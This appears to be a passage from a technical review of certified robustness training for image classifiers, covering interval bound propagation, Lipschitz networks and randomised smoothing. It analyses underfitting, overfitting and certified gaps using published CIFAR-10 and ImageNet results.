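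The dual method also relaxes each unstable ReLU. Finding the smallest margin in the relaxed network is a linear programme, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Every linear programme has a related problem called its dual, and here any feasible solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the margin. The method constructs such a solution with a backward pass through the network, which takes much less computation than solving the programme. CROWN-IBP is a compromise that uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds only for the final output.

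Training with tighter bounds does not always produce better networks. In *CTBENCH*, CROWN-IBP reaches a certified accuracy of 32.6% on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255, compared with 35.3% for plain IBP. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes this to discontinuities in the loss, which make tighter relaxations harder to optimise. The ranking depends on the norm and radius. De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that the dual method had lower clean and attack error than IBP on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ radius 2/255, and was also the best of the relaxations they tried for $\ell_2$ perturbations.

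### Why training on intervals often underfits

Interval bounds are tight only if contributions to a neuron do not cancel. For example, a network might take a four-pixel image and have two hidden neurons, one computing the left half minus the right half and the other the top half minus the bottom half. If both are active and the next layer adds them, the result is twice the top-left pixel minus twice the bottom-right pixel. Changing every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ can move this sum by at most $4\varepsilon$. IBP gives each hidden neuron a radius of $4\varepsilon$ and the sum a radius of $8\varepsilon$, because it does not account for the other two pixels cancelling.

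For two consecutive linear layers, the true radius is $|W_2W_1|\varepsilon$ and the interval radius is $|W_2||W_1|\varepsilon$. They are equal only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. If no weight is zero, every hidden neuron must then have the same pattern of positive and negative weights across the inputs, or its exact opposite. Such a network could not contain both a left–right and a top–bottom detector. Training on the IBP loss pushes the weights towards such patterns, even where cancellation would help classification.

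*CTBENCH* measures this pressure with propagation tightness, the ratio of the optimal radius to the interval radius when each ReLU is replaced locally by a linear function. In the four-pixel example, the ratio is one half. On MNIST at radius 0.1 and CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, networks with lower propagation tightness had higher certified accuracy, and the best networks had values close to zero. The relationship was unclear at the larger radii of 0.3 and 8/255, where tightness was much higher.

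Switching neurons off also tightens the bounds, as the example at $x=-1$ shows. Earlier work found that IBP does this systematically and considered it harmful. But on MNIST at radius 0.1, *CTBENCH* found that two newer methods switched off more neurons than IBP and still had better clean and certified accuracy, so inactive neurons alone do not explain the poor fit.

Training with bound propagation can greatly reduce clean accuracy. The seven-layer network in *CTBENCH* has a clean test accuracy of 91.3% on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training, but only 67.5% after IBP training at radius 2/255 and 48.5% at 8/255. The Fashion-MNIST networks of Song and colleagues were inaccurate on their training images too, which shows underfitting and helps explain their small certified gaps. Low test accuracy alone would not show underfitting, since overfitting can also cause it. Accuracy falls less on MNIST,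 an easier task, where clean accuracy is 98.9% after IBP training at radius 0.1 and 99.5% after ordinary training.

The restriction also reduces robustness less than it reduces clean accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, IBP's accuracy under attack is 35.5%, close to the 35.9% that *CTBENCH* reports for PGD training, although IBP's clean accuracy is 30 points lower. De Palma and colleagues found that with shallower networks, longer training and large radii, pure IBP was more robust to attacks than a strong form of PGD training.

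Networks trained on interval bounds can also overfit. Mao, Balauca and Vechev found in *CTBENCH* that published settings frequently caused strong overfitting. They added an $L_1$ penalty on the absolute size of the network's weights and increased it until training and validation performance roughly matched. For IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a small penalty raised certified accuracy from 55.45% to 55.99%, while one five times as large reduced it to 54.11%. At 8/255, even the small penalty reduced it, from 35.28% to 34.36%. These are single runs and the differences are small, but the results fit the idea that interval training at a large radius already restricts the network enough.

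The gap is also hard to interpret because they tuned the penalty to reduce it on the same validation images they used for the reported accuracies. The gap could be larger on new images.

### What happens when the network gets wider

Song and colleagues found that widening their IBP network for Yale Face reduced underfitting only up to a point. The network had four convolutional blocks with $s$, $2s$, $4s$ and $8s$ output channels, and $s$ was 8 in the main experiments. As $s$ increased, certified training accuracy rose and then fell, and so did the accuracy of a membership inference attack that used the verified worst-case predictions. This suggests that the difference between those predictions on training and test images also grew and then shrank.

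Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 showed no such decline, and wider networks fitted the attacked training images better. A width scale of 2 was enough to fit the data at radius 2/255, but radius 8/255 required a scale of 8.

Song and colleagues attribute the decline under IBP to looser bounds, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose a neuron has $n$ inputs, each with interval radius $r$. Standard initial weights are typically about $1/\sqrt n$ in size, which keeps the neuron's output at a similar scale whatever the width. But the output's interval radius is about $n\times r/\sqrt n=\sqrt n\,r$, so making a layer four times as wide doubles the interval radius in the next layer, and the effect compounds with depth. Training has to undo this growth by shrinking weights or lining up their signs, which uses up some of the added capacity.

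The decline may not occur in every wide network. *CTBENCH* starts IBP training from rescaled weights that keep the growth of the intervals constant, and cites later work that recommends making IBP networks wider instead of deeper. Song and colleagues used one dataset and a 2019 training method, and with better initial weights the decline might disappear or start only at greater widths.

### Losses that mix attacks with bounds

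An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and IBP gives an upper bound. Training on attacks alone produces networks that are hard to verify. For example, *CTBENCH* trained a network with PGD at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 that reached an attack accuracy of 72.4%, but the verifier certified none of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. Training on IBP bounds alone makes networks easy to verify but restricts them too much. Recent methods aim for a loss between the two bounds.

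SABR runs a PGD attack to find a high-loss point inside the allowed box, then applies IBP only to a smaller box around that point. In the earlier example, a small box with 0.4 times the original radius has radius 0.12, and the interval bounds on $f$ around any point near $x=1$ become $[0.26,0.74]$. These bounds are positive, so the loss puts much less pressure on $a$ than before, even though ordinary IBP cannot certify $x=1$.

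MTL-IBP averages the two losses,

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{PGD}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

Training with $\alpha=1$ is IBP training, and training with $\alpha=0$ is adversarial training. For CIFAR-10, *CTBENCH* searched values of $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 0.05 at radius 2/255 and between 0.4 and 0.6 at radius 8/255, so the larger radius needs much more weight on the interval bounds.

Neither loss is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst case, but the certificates remain valid because a separate verifier produces them after training. The verifier uses branch and bound, which splits unstable neurons into their on and off cases and bounds each case separately. It can certify many points where the interval bounds fail.

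The table gives CIFAR-10 test results from *CTBENCH*, in per cent. The last column gives two estimates of the share of unstable neurons. The lower counts neurons that switched between on and off across sampled inputs, and the higher counts all neurons that could switch according to the interval bounds.

| Training method | Clean / certified at 8/255 | Clean / certified at 2/255 | Undecided at 2/255 | Unstable neurons at 2/255 |
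|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 48.51 / 35.28 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 0.11 | 0.97–1.26 |
| CROWN-IBP | 48.25 / 32.59 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 0.17 | 1.16–1.69 |
| SABR | 52.71 / 35.34 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 1.95 | 1.37–2.82 |
| MTL-IBP | 54.28 / 35.41 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 3.28 | 1.53–3.42 |

At 2/255, the mixed losses improve clean accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points over IBP and certified accuracy by about 8. The resulting networks have looser interval bounds and a larger share of undecided points, though still below 4%. Undecided points can therefore add at most 3.3 percentage points to the certified gap of any network in the table at this radius. *CTBENCH* also shows that reducing the influence of the intervals raises both accuracies only up to a point, beyond which clean accuracy keeps rising while certified accuracy falls sharply.

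Progress is much smaller at 8/255, where MTL-IBP certifies only 13 more of the 10,000 test images than IBP, although its clean accuracy is nearly six points higher.

Networks trained by different methods also tend to fail on the same inputs. *CTBENCH* compared six certified networks on MNIST at radius 0.3, and each failed to certify between about 600 and 640 test images. All six failed on the same 452 images, an overlap that would almost never occur if the failures were independent. These images seem to be hard for this whole family of methods. If a network can still certify equally hard images in its training set, these test images would add to the certified gap whichever method is used.

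Kaulen and colleagues compared IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP again in 2026, searching for the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy rather than picking one configuration per method. SABR and MTL-IBP gave the best trade-offs at 2/255. The differences were modest at 8/255, where each of the four methods gave some of the best trade-offs. Better tuning raised CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy at 2/255 by nearly six points over the best published result, so part of the apparent progress since the older methods came from poorly tuned baselines.

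Kaulen and colleagues followed the common practice of tuning on the test set, then repeated the CIFAR-10 tuning with a fifth of the training images held out for validation. Every set of trade-offs from the second round was worse than the one tuned on the test set. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these networks generalise. Some of the drop may instead come from having fewer training images, unless the final networks were retrained on all of them.

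Melis and colleagues propose another mixed loss, AD-CERT. It keeps the IBP term but replaces the true label in the attack term with an adversarially trained teacher network's predictions on the clean image. They report state-of-the-art certified accuracy on several benchmarks, and an advantage of up to 5.4 points over a method that copies the teacher's internal features. The teacher's softer labels might also make the training images harder to memorise, but higher test accuracy alone doesn't show that they do.

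### A puzzling result with generated data

More training data is a common remedy for overfitting. Generated images help Lipschitz networks but can hurt MTL-IBP. In *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues trained MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255 with up to ten million images from a diffusion model, and certified test accuracy fell from about 35% to zero.

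The table lists their results for $\alpha=0.5$, in per cent. The third column is calculated as the number of epochs times 50,000, divided by the total number of real and generated images. An asterisk marks results on the part of the test set that the verifier finished within 24 hours.

| Epochs | Generated images | Scaled epochs | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | none | 520 | 54.68 | 35.95 |
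| 260 | none | 260 | 53.69 | 35.08 |
| 520 | 50,000 | 260 | 55.64 | 34.74 |
| 520 | 100,000 | 173 | 55.88 | 34.57 |
| 260 | 50,000 | 130 | 55.46 | 34.14 |
| 520 | 200,000 | 104 | 57.34 | 33.05 |
| 260 | 100,000 | 87 | 57.70 | 32.04 |
| 260 | 200,000 | 52 | 66.04* | 21.07* |
| 520 | 500,000 | 47 | 68.63* | 17.57* |
| 520 | 1 million | 25 | 79.10* | 0.54* |
| 260 | 500,000 | 24 | 79.31* | 0.34* |
| 520 | 5 million | 5 | 94.60* | 0.00* |
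| 260 | 5 million | 3 | 94.60 | 0.00 |

Poor image quality is unlikely to have caused the collapse in certified accuracy, because clean accuracy on real test images rose to about 95%. Loose bounds do not explain it either. Altstidl and colleagues note that verification often finished quickly for the networks with 0% certified accuracy, because a PGD attack had already found adversarial examples. A lack of capacity also fits poorly, because doubling the number of epochs with 500,000 generated images raised certified accuracy from 0.34% to 17.57% in the same architecture.

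The training schedule appears to explain these results. Certified accuracy falls steadily as the number of scaled epochs rises, and runs with similar numbers of scaled epochs have similar accuracy even when one uses twice as many generated images as the other. This would happen if the software scheduled the gradual increase of the radius by passes through the enlarged dataset, while each training epoch still used only 50,000 images. With five million generated images, the increase would take about 100 times as long, and the radius would still be close to zero when training ended.

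At radius zero, the attack loss and the IBP loss both equal the clean loss, so the choice of $\alpha$ should make no difference. Without generated images, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.05 in the 260-epoch runs raised clean accuracy from 53.69% to 64.58%, though the second figure was measured on a partial test set. With five million generated images, the two clean accuracies were 94.60% and 94.67%.

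This explanation is an inference from the published accuracies, and confirming it would require checking the training code. Altstidl and colleagues conclude that MTL-IBP cannot benefit from generated data, but if the schedule was at fault, most of their runs do not test that claim. The closest comparison is between the two runs with 260 scaled epochs. The run with 50,000 generated images had a certified accuracy 0.3 points lower and a clean accuracy 2 points higher. Even these runs differ in length, so a fair test would need to keep the number of training steps the same, as well as the step at which the radius reaches 8/255.

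## Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

Bound propagation can be tight at training images and loose at new ones, which makes its certified gap hard to interpret. The certificate for a Lipschitz network is simpler because it uses one limit, the same for every input, on how fast the scores can change. Whether a correctly classified image is certified therefore depends only on its margin.

### From margin to certificate

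Let $s(x)$ be the network's list of class scores, and suppose $s$ is 1-Lipschitz in the $\ell_2$ norm, so that moving the input by a distance $\varepsilon$ moves the list of scores by at most $\varepsilon$. Write $v$ for the change in the scores. The lead of the true class $y$ over another class $c$ then changes by $v_y-v_c$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

$$|v_y-v_c| \;\le\; \sqrt2\,\sqrt{v_y^2+v_c^2} \;\le\; \sqrt2\,\varepsilon.$$

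In the worst case, the true class's score falls by $\varepsilon/\sqrt2$ and the other score rises by the same amount. A point therefore has a certificate at radius $\varepsilon$ whenever its margin satisfies

$$m(x) = s_y(x)-\max_{c\neq y}s_c(x) \;>\; \sqrt2\,\varepsilon.$$

Prach and Lampert use this condition to compute certified accuracy. At radius 36/255, the margin threshold is about 0.20. An image with a margin of 0.50 is certified up to a radius of $0.50/\sqrt2\approx0.35$, or 90/255. An image with a margin of 0.15 is still classified correctly, but its certificate reaches only 27/255, so it doesn't count as certified at 36/255.

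*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024) gives $\sqrt2K\varepsilon$ as the threshold that the gap between the top two scores must exceed, for a network with Lipschitz constant at most $K$. Multiplying every score by ten does not make certification easier, because $K$ also rises tenfold. The factor $\sqrt2$ applies when $K$ bounds the list of scores as a whole. If $K$ only bounds each score separately, two scores can each move by $K\varepsilon$ in opposite directions, and the threshold becomes $2K\varepsilon$.

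For a set of points $S$, let $G_S(t)$ be the share with a margin above $t$. Clean accuracy is $G_S(0)$ and certified accuracy is $G_S(\sqrt2\varepsilon)$, so

$$\text{certified gap}_\varepsilon = G_{\text{train}}(\sqrt2\,\varepsilon)-G_{\text{test}}(\sqrt2\,\varepsilon).$$

The certified gap at radius $\varepsilon$ is thus the share of training points with margins above $\sqrt2\varepsilon$ minus the share of test points with margins above it, and one pass over both sets is enough to compute it at every radius. It exceeds the clean gap when margins between 0 and $\sqrt2\varepsilon$ are more common among test points than among training points. In one of Prach and Lampert's CIFAR-10 networks, 93% of training images and 62% of test images have margins above 0.20, and these shares are the network's certified accuracies.

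The limit on the slope does little by itself to keep these distributions close. One class's lead over another can change by up to $\sqrt2\,r$ between two images a distance $r$ apart. A CIFAR-10 test image is typically 9.9 from its nearest training image, so the lead can change by up to 14 between them, which is 70 times the threshold. A network can therefore satisfy the limit with large margins at all its training images and negative margins at most test images.

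The certificate also assumes that the scores change as fast as the limit allows in the worst direction. If they change at half that rate around an image, the image is robust to twice its certified radius. These networks can therefore have undecided points too, even though the verifier applies the same calculation everywhere.

### Keeping every layer within the limit

The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, so limiting each layer's constant to 1 also limits the whole network's constant to 1. For a linear layer with weight matrix $W$, the constant is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector.

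It is hard to limit the Lipschitz constant without also shrinking the differences between images. If ten layers each shrink a difference by 10%, the overall bound is still 1, but only about 35% of the original difference remains, and the margins shrink with it. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they leave every length unchanged. Activation functions can also shrink differences. ReLU turns the pair $(3,-4)$ into $(3,0)$, which shortens it from 5 to 3, whereas MaxMin, the common replacement, sorts each pair of values and so preserves its length.

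Several methods calculate an orthogonal matrix from unrestricted parameters, which gradient descent can then adjust freely. Prach and Lampert use two cheaper layers. AOL rescales the columns of an ordinary weight matrix until it can no longer stretch any vector. CPL computes

$$x - \frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W^{\top}\text{ReLU}(Wx),$$

where $\|W\|_2$ is the largest stretching factor. With a single input and $W=1$, this equals $x-2\,\text{ReLU}(x)=-|x|$, which folds the number line at zero and has a slope of exactly 1 or −1 on either side.

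GloRo estimates each layer's Lipschitz constant during training and includes the resulting certificate in the loss, so gradient descent keeps the constant small without a hard limit.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu and colleagues keep the matrices orthogonal by multiplying each one by a small rotation at every gradient descent update. Calculating the rotation exactly takes a matrix exponential, but the first few terms of its series are accurate enough for small updates, and a correction once per epoch removes the accumulated error.

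LipNeXt also replaces convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels. A convolution that treats each channel separately and wraps around at the image's edges preserves every length only if its filter has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the channel and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and uses orthogonal matrices to mix channels. On the same hardware, an epoch of ImageNet training took 8.9 minutes for the one-billion-parameter version and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, an earlier network with 86 million parameters.

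### How the loss sets the margins

An ordinary network can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss on correctly classified points by scaling up its scores, but a Lipschitz network can do this only up to a limit. If two images of different classes lie a distance $D$ apart, their margins add up to at most $\sqrt2D$. The loss determines how the network distributes these limited margins, mainly through its offset and temperature.

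The offset $u$ is subtracted from the true class's score before the loss is calculated, and the temperature $t$ then divides the scores. With a single competing class, the loss is, up to a constant factor,

$$\log\big(1+e^{(u-m)/t}\big).$$

The loss's gradient falls to half its maximum when the margin $m$ equals the offset $u$, and keeps shrinking as the margin grows. Prach and Lampert normally set both $u$ and the temperature $t$ to 1/4. A margin of 1/4 certifies a radius of 45/255, slightly beyond their usual 36/255. At a margin of 1, only 5% of the maximum gradient remains. Raising the offset to $\sqrt2$ at the same temperature leaves 84% at that margin, so training continues to enlarge margins that are already large enough to certify a radius of 36/255.

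Béthune, Boissin and colleagues study the temperature in *Pay attention to your loss*. They define it as a factor $\tau$ that multiplies the scores, so a large $\tau$ corresponds to a small $t$. When $\tau$ is large, the loss depends mainly on points that the network misclassifies or barely gets right. As $\tau$ approaches zero, an increase in margin counts equally at every point, so the best network is the one with the highest average margin, where misclassified points have negative margins.

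The function with the highest average margin can have very poor accuracy. Suppose one class has 20 points on a line at 0, 4, 8 and so on, and the other has 20 points at 3, 7, 11 and so on. A 1-Lipschitz function can classify all 40 points correctly, with every output at least 0.5 from zero. The 1-Lipschitz function with the highest average margin keeps rising from each point to the next, so it changes sign only once and classifies at most 21 of the 40 points correctly.

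Béthune and colleagues measured the trade-off by training a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without augmentation. The table gives their test results in per cent, and its last column is attack accuracy minus certified accuracy at 36/255. The attack accuracies appear to come from 1,000 images, which would give a standard error of about 1.6 points.

| $\tau$ | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Undecided at 36/255 |
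|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 21.8 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 25.5 | 13.1 | 13.9 |
| 2 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 33.0 | 23.1 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 29.3 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 30.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.25 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 33.5 | 29.7 | 2.5 |

The best $\tau$ falls as the radius grows, from 2 at 36/255 to 0.5 at 108/255. A low $\tau$ also makes the certificates tighter, probably because the scores then change at close to the maximum rate around most images.

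The temperature also affects the clean gap. Béthune and colleagues found that with a larger $\tau$, the same architecture needs more training images to close the gap. With a small $\tau$, it generalises well but its accuracy soon stops improving, which they describe as underfitting.

Prach and Lampert report a more extreme comparison on CIFAR-10. Before computing the loss, they divided the scores by their standard deviation plus a constant, then subtracted an offset from the true class's score. When the constant was zero, the loss did not depend on the size of the scores, so training did not encourage larger margins. Clean test accuracy was 93.2%, and certified accuracy at radius 36/255 was 0.0%. With a constant of 1/10, the same architecture reached 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy. The 1-Lipschitz architecture itself evidently does not prevent good clean accuracy on new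 images.

### Certifying almost the whole training set

Prach and Lampert tried to make two Lipschitz networks overfit CIFAR-10, to find out whether such networks have too little capacity to fit it robustly. They used a convolutional network with CPL layers and an AOL multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a plain stack of fully connected layers. They switched off augmentation, raised the offset to $\sqrt2$ and trained for 3,000 epochs.

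Both networks fitted the training set robustly. The verifier certified almost all the training images for the MLP even at $\ell_2$ radius 1, about seven times the usual 36/255. This result is consistent with the offset, since radius 1 requires a margin of exactly $\sqrt2$. It is also geometrically possible, because the closest images of different classes in the CIFAR-10 sample are 3.61 apart, so balls of radius 1 around them do not overlap.

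Certified accuracy was much lower on the test set at every radius, for both networks. Neither loose certificates on the training images nor a lack of capacity to fit those images can therefore explain the poor test results. Prach and Lampert caution that a network might need far more capacity to be robust on the whole distribution of photographs than to fit the 50,000 training images. They expect larger networks to help once the training set is several orders of magnitude larger.

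Béthune and colleagues tested memorisation more directly by assigning random labels to the images of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Their 1-Lipschitz network reached 99.96% clean accuracy on this training set, but that figure does not measure the margins. Dividing the scores of any network with a finite Lipschitz constant $L$ by $L$ makes the network 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions, but the margins can be far too small for a useful certificate.

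A network with two hidden layers, trained with cross-entropy at $\tau=256$, had a certified training accuracy of 38% at a radius of 36/255 and 2% at 72/255. A loss that combines the average margin with a heavy penalty for margins below 36/255 raised these figures to 91% and 19%, with clean training accuracy still at 99.8%. On new images, clean accuracy was 1%, the level of random guessing, and certified accuracy was zero.

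The second network has a certified gap of 91 points at 36/255 on data with no pattern to learn, so it must have memorised the images. This shows that a Lipschitz network can memorise its training images, but not how much of an ordinary certified gap comes from memorisation, because a network trained on genuine labels can also learn patterns that carry over to new images.

### The case for underfitting

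Other researchers regard underfitting as the main problem. In the 2024 paper, Hu and colleagues write that leading Lipschitz methods tend to underfit more than overfit. Their example is LiResNet, an earlier convolutional design that uses GloRo. Its results improved little beyond about a dozen blocks of 512 channels, and at that size it still lacked the capacity to overfit the CIFAR-10 training set.

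They suggest that slightly loose bounds on individual layers compound with depth, so the product of the bounds greatly overstates the network's true Lipschitz constant and the training penalty restricts the network far more than necessary. To add capacity another way, they attached eight large fully connected layers with orthogonal weights. Together with better generated training images, this raised certified test accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 from 70.0% to 78.1%. Both changes contributed, so the total gain does not measure the effect of capacity alone.

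Hu and colleagues make a similar claim in *LipNeXt*, that Lipschitz models often underfit even small datasets such as CIFAR-100 and do much worse on ImageNet. They trained separate networks for two radii on ImageNet:

| Parameters | Clean / certified at 36/255 | Clean / certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| 2 billion | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

Doubling the network's size raised certified accuracy by about one point at each radius. The reported improvement over earlier Lipschitz networks is 8 points at radius 1 and 3 points at 36/255. The 3-point improvement is over networks trained without generated images. With generated images, BRONet reached 40.7%, only half a point below the larger LipNeXt.

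The effect of size is clearer on a subset of 400 ImageNet classes. At a fixed depth of 32 blocks, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, with a gain at every step. At a fixed width of 2,048, extra depth stopped helping after 64 blocks.

These results show that larger networks do better on ImageNet, but not that the smaller ones underfit. Ordinary neural networks often improve on test data as they grow, even after they fit every training point. Distinguishing underfitting from poorer generalisation would again require certified accuracy on the training set.

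### Do the two views conflict?

Prach and Lampert's experiment refutes the claim that Lipschitz networks in general cannot fit the CIFAR-10 training set. The narrower claim about LiResNet can still be true, because its architecture, its way of limiting the Lipschitz constant and its training all differ from those in the experiment.

Augmentation is probably the most important difference in training. It gives the network new crops and flips of each photograph in every epoch, so the network has to fit many more images. Prach and Lampert's network with augmentation and the usual loss certified 93% of the training images at 36/255. Without augmentation, the MLP could certify training images even at a much larger radius. They also note that fitting the training set robustly seems to take many epochs. LiResNet is usually trained for 800 epochs, so it might have fitted more of the training set with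 longer training.

A larger radius requires a larger margin on every image, so a network that can fit CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 may be unable to fit it at radius 1, though the MLP could fit it at both. The dataset matters even more than the radius. ImageNet has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, so results on CIFAR-10's 50,000 small images are weak evidence about whether a network has the capacity to fit ImageNet.

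Underfitting and overfitting can also occur in the same network. The share of test images without a certificate is the sum of two parts:

$$100\%-\text{certified}(\text{test}) = \big(100\%-\text{certified}(\text{train})\big)+\text{certified gap}.$$

Of the 38 points for Prach and Lampert's network with augmentation, 7 come from training images that it fails to certify and 31 come from the gap. The two parts are not independent, because a change that improves the fit to the training set may widen the gap. Still, generalisation appears to be the larger problem for this network on CIFAR-10.

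The number of parameters is a poor guide to certified accuracy. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained without extra data that *LipNeXt* lists, one with 18 million parameters has a certified accuracy of 64.3% at 36/255, and another with 236 million reaches 64.4%. The LipNeXt network itself reaches 71.2% with 64 million. The design and the loss evidently matter more than size alone. The ImageNet results at increasing widths better support adding capacity, though the certified gap there is unknown.

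### Two meanings of robust overfitting

A second apparent contradiction arises because two papers use the term "robust overfitting" differently. Prach and Lampert use it for their result that certified accuracy is much higher on the training set than on the test set. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is not an issue for the certified training methods they tested, but they mean a fall in certified test accuracy as training continues, a well-known problem in adversarial training.

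For every network, certified accuracy differed by less than half a percentage point between the best epoch and the last. If anything, this difference overstates the decline, because the best of many epochs benefits from chance fluctuations. A small difference would appear even if the underlying accuracy had stayed level.

A network can have a large gap without a decline in test accuracy. For example, certified test accuracy may rise to 62% and stay there while certified training accuracy continues to 93%. In *Raising the Bar*, SortNet, a network with a limited Lipschitz constant in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, had a clean gap of 12.89 points when trained on CIFAR-10 without generated images or dropout, which randomly disables neurons during training. Yet its accuracy at the last epoch was within half a point of its best, as it was for the other networks.

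Comparing the best and last epochs of one run also doesn't show what a longer run would do. When Altstidl and colleagues doubled the training of this SortNet from 3,000 to 6,000 epochs, its final certified accuracy at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255 fell from 37.44% to 36.50%. For their largest LiResNet, tripling the training from 800 to 2,400 epochs raised certified accuracy at $\ell_2$ radius 36/255 only from 65.09% to 65.21%. They note that a different random seed can change the result by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, so even SortNet's fall may be due to chance.

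In *LipNeXt*, Hu and colleagues use the term in another way, to mean the fall in certified test accuracy, seen only at the larger radii, when they enlarged their CIFAR-10 network. The table compares the change, in percentage points, with the effect of raising $\tau$ from 1 to 2 in the small network of Béthune and colleagues.

| Change | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
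|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, from 64 to 256 million parameters | +3.5 | +2.0 | −0.4 | −2.6 |
| Small network, $\tau$ from 1 to 2 | +5.9 | +1.3 | −3.2 | −6.1 |

In both cases, the network classifies more test images correctly but gives fewer of them a large margin. This similarity makes it more plausible that the larger LipNeXt traded margin for accuracy, as a network can when the temperature changes, and did not overfit more. The comparison can't rule out overfitting, because a larger $\tau$ also tends to widen the clean gap.

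## Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing averages a network's predictions over random noise added to the input, so that the averaged prediction changes slowly as the input moves. It doesn't restrict the network itself, whereas a Lipschitz network gets its certificate from limits on its layers.

### From votes to a radius

Let $f$ be an ordinary trained network, the base classifier. Smoothing adds an independent normal random value with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, and the smoothed classifier $g$ predicts the class that $f$ then picks most often:

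$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\; P\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Write $p_A$ for the probability of the top class and $p_B$ for that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that the prediction of $g$ is constant within $\ell_2$ distance

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Earlier guarantees, the first of which used inequalities from the theory of differential privacy, gave smaller radii for the same probabilities. Since $p_B$ is at most $1-p_A$, the radius is always at least

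$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

which is the exact form for two classes.

The proof bounds how far a shift $\delta$ of the input can lower the probability of class A, given only that $f$ returns class A with probability $p_A$ on noisy copies of $x$. The worst possible $f$ separates the classes with a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. After the shift, it returns class A with probability $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|$ is below $R$.

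At $\sigma=0.25$, a correctly classified image with $p_A=0.99$ has a certified radius of $0.25\times2.33=0.58$. Another with $p_A=0.70$ has a radius of $0.25\times0.52=0.13$, just short of the usual 36/255, or 0.14. The worst shift of length 36/255 could lower the two probabilities to 0.96 and 0.48, so the correct class could lose its majority on the second image. The cutoff for certification at this radius is $p_A=0.714$.

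The two-class form gives a smaller radius than the full formula when the remaining votes are spread over several classes. If the runner-up at the second image had a probability of only 0.15, the full formula would give a radius of 0.20. The standard procedure still uses the two-class form, so it leaves some robust images undecided. Others remain undecided because even the full formula gives a radius that must hold for the least robust $f$ with the given probabilities, and the actual network may be more robust.

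### What finite sampling costs

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues therefore use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 new ones to count how often the network predicts it. From this count they calculate a lower confidence bound, which has at most a 0.001 chance of exceeding the true $p_A$, and put it into the two-class formula. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

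The table shows the effect of the number of samples, calculated for $\sigma=0.25$ and the same 0.001 chance of error.

| Noisy copies | Votes needed for radius 36/255 | Radius if 99% of votes agree | Radius if all votes agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86% | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 72.8% | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 71.8% | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| No limit | 71.4% | 0.58 | No limit |

With 100,000 noisy copies of each image, sampling reduces certified accuracy only slightly at small radii. It has more effect at large radii, because even a unanimous vote cannot certify a radius above 0.95. Above that radius, the certified gap is zero, however differently the network performs on training and test images.

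Small samples reduce the certified radius far more. When *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) used 100 copies as a baseline, the average certified radius, which counts misclassified images as zero, fell by more than half. Prach and Lampert used 1,000 copies and skipped the confidence bound in their experiments on dataset size, so their smoothing results are estimates of robust accuracy without a guarantee.

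### Where the gap arises

Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy of $x$ the correct label. As *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) points out, the certified radius is essentially a function of this accuracy under noise. Let $H_S(t)$ be the share of images in a set $S$ with $q(x)>t$. With unlimited samples and the two-class form,

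$$\text{certified gap}_\varepsilon=H_{\text{train}}\big(\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)\big)-H_{\text{test}}\big(\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)\big).$$

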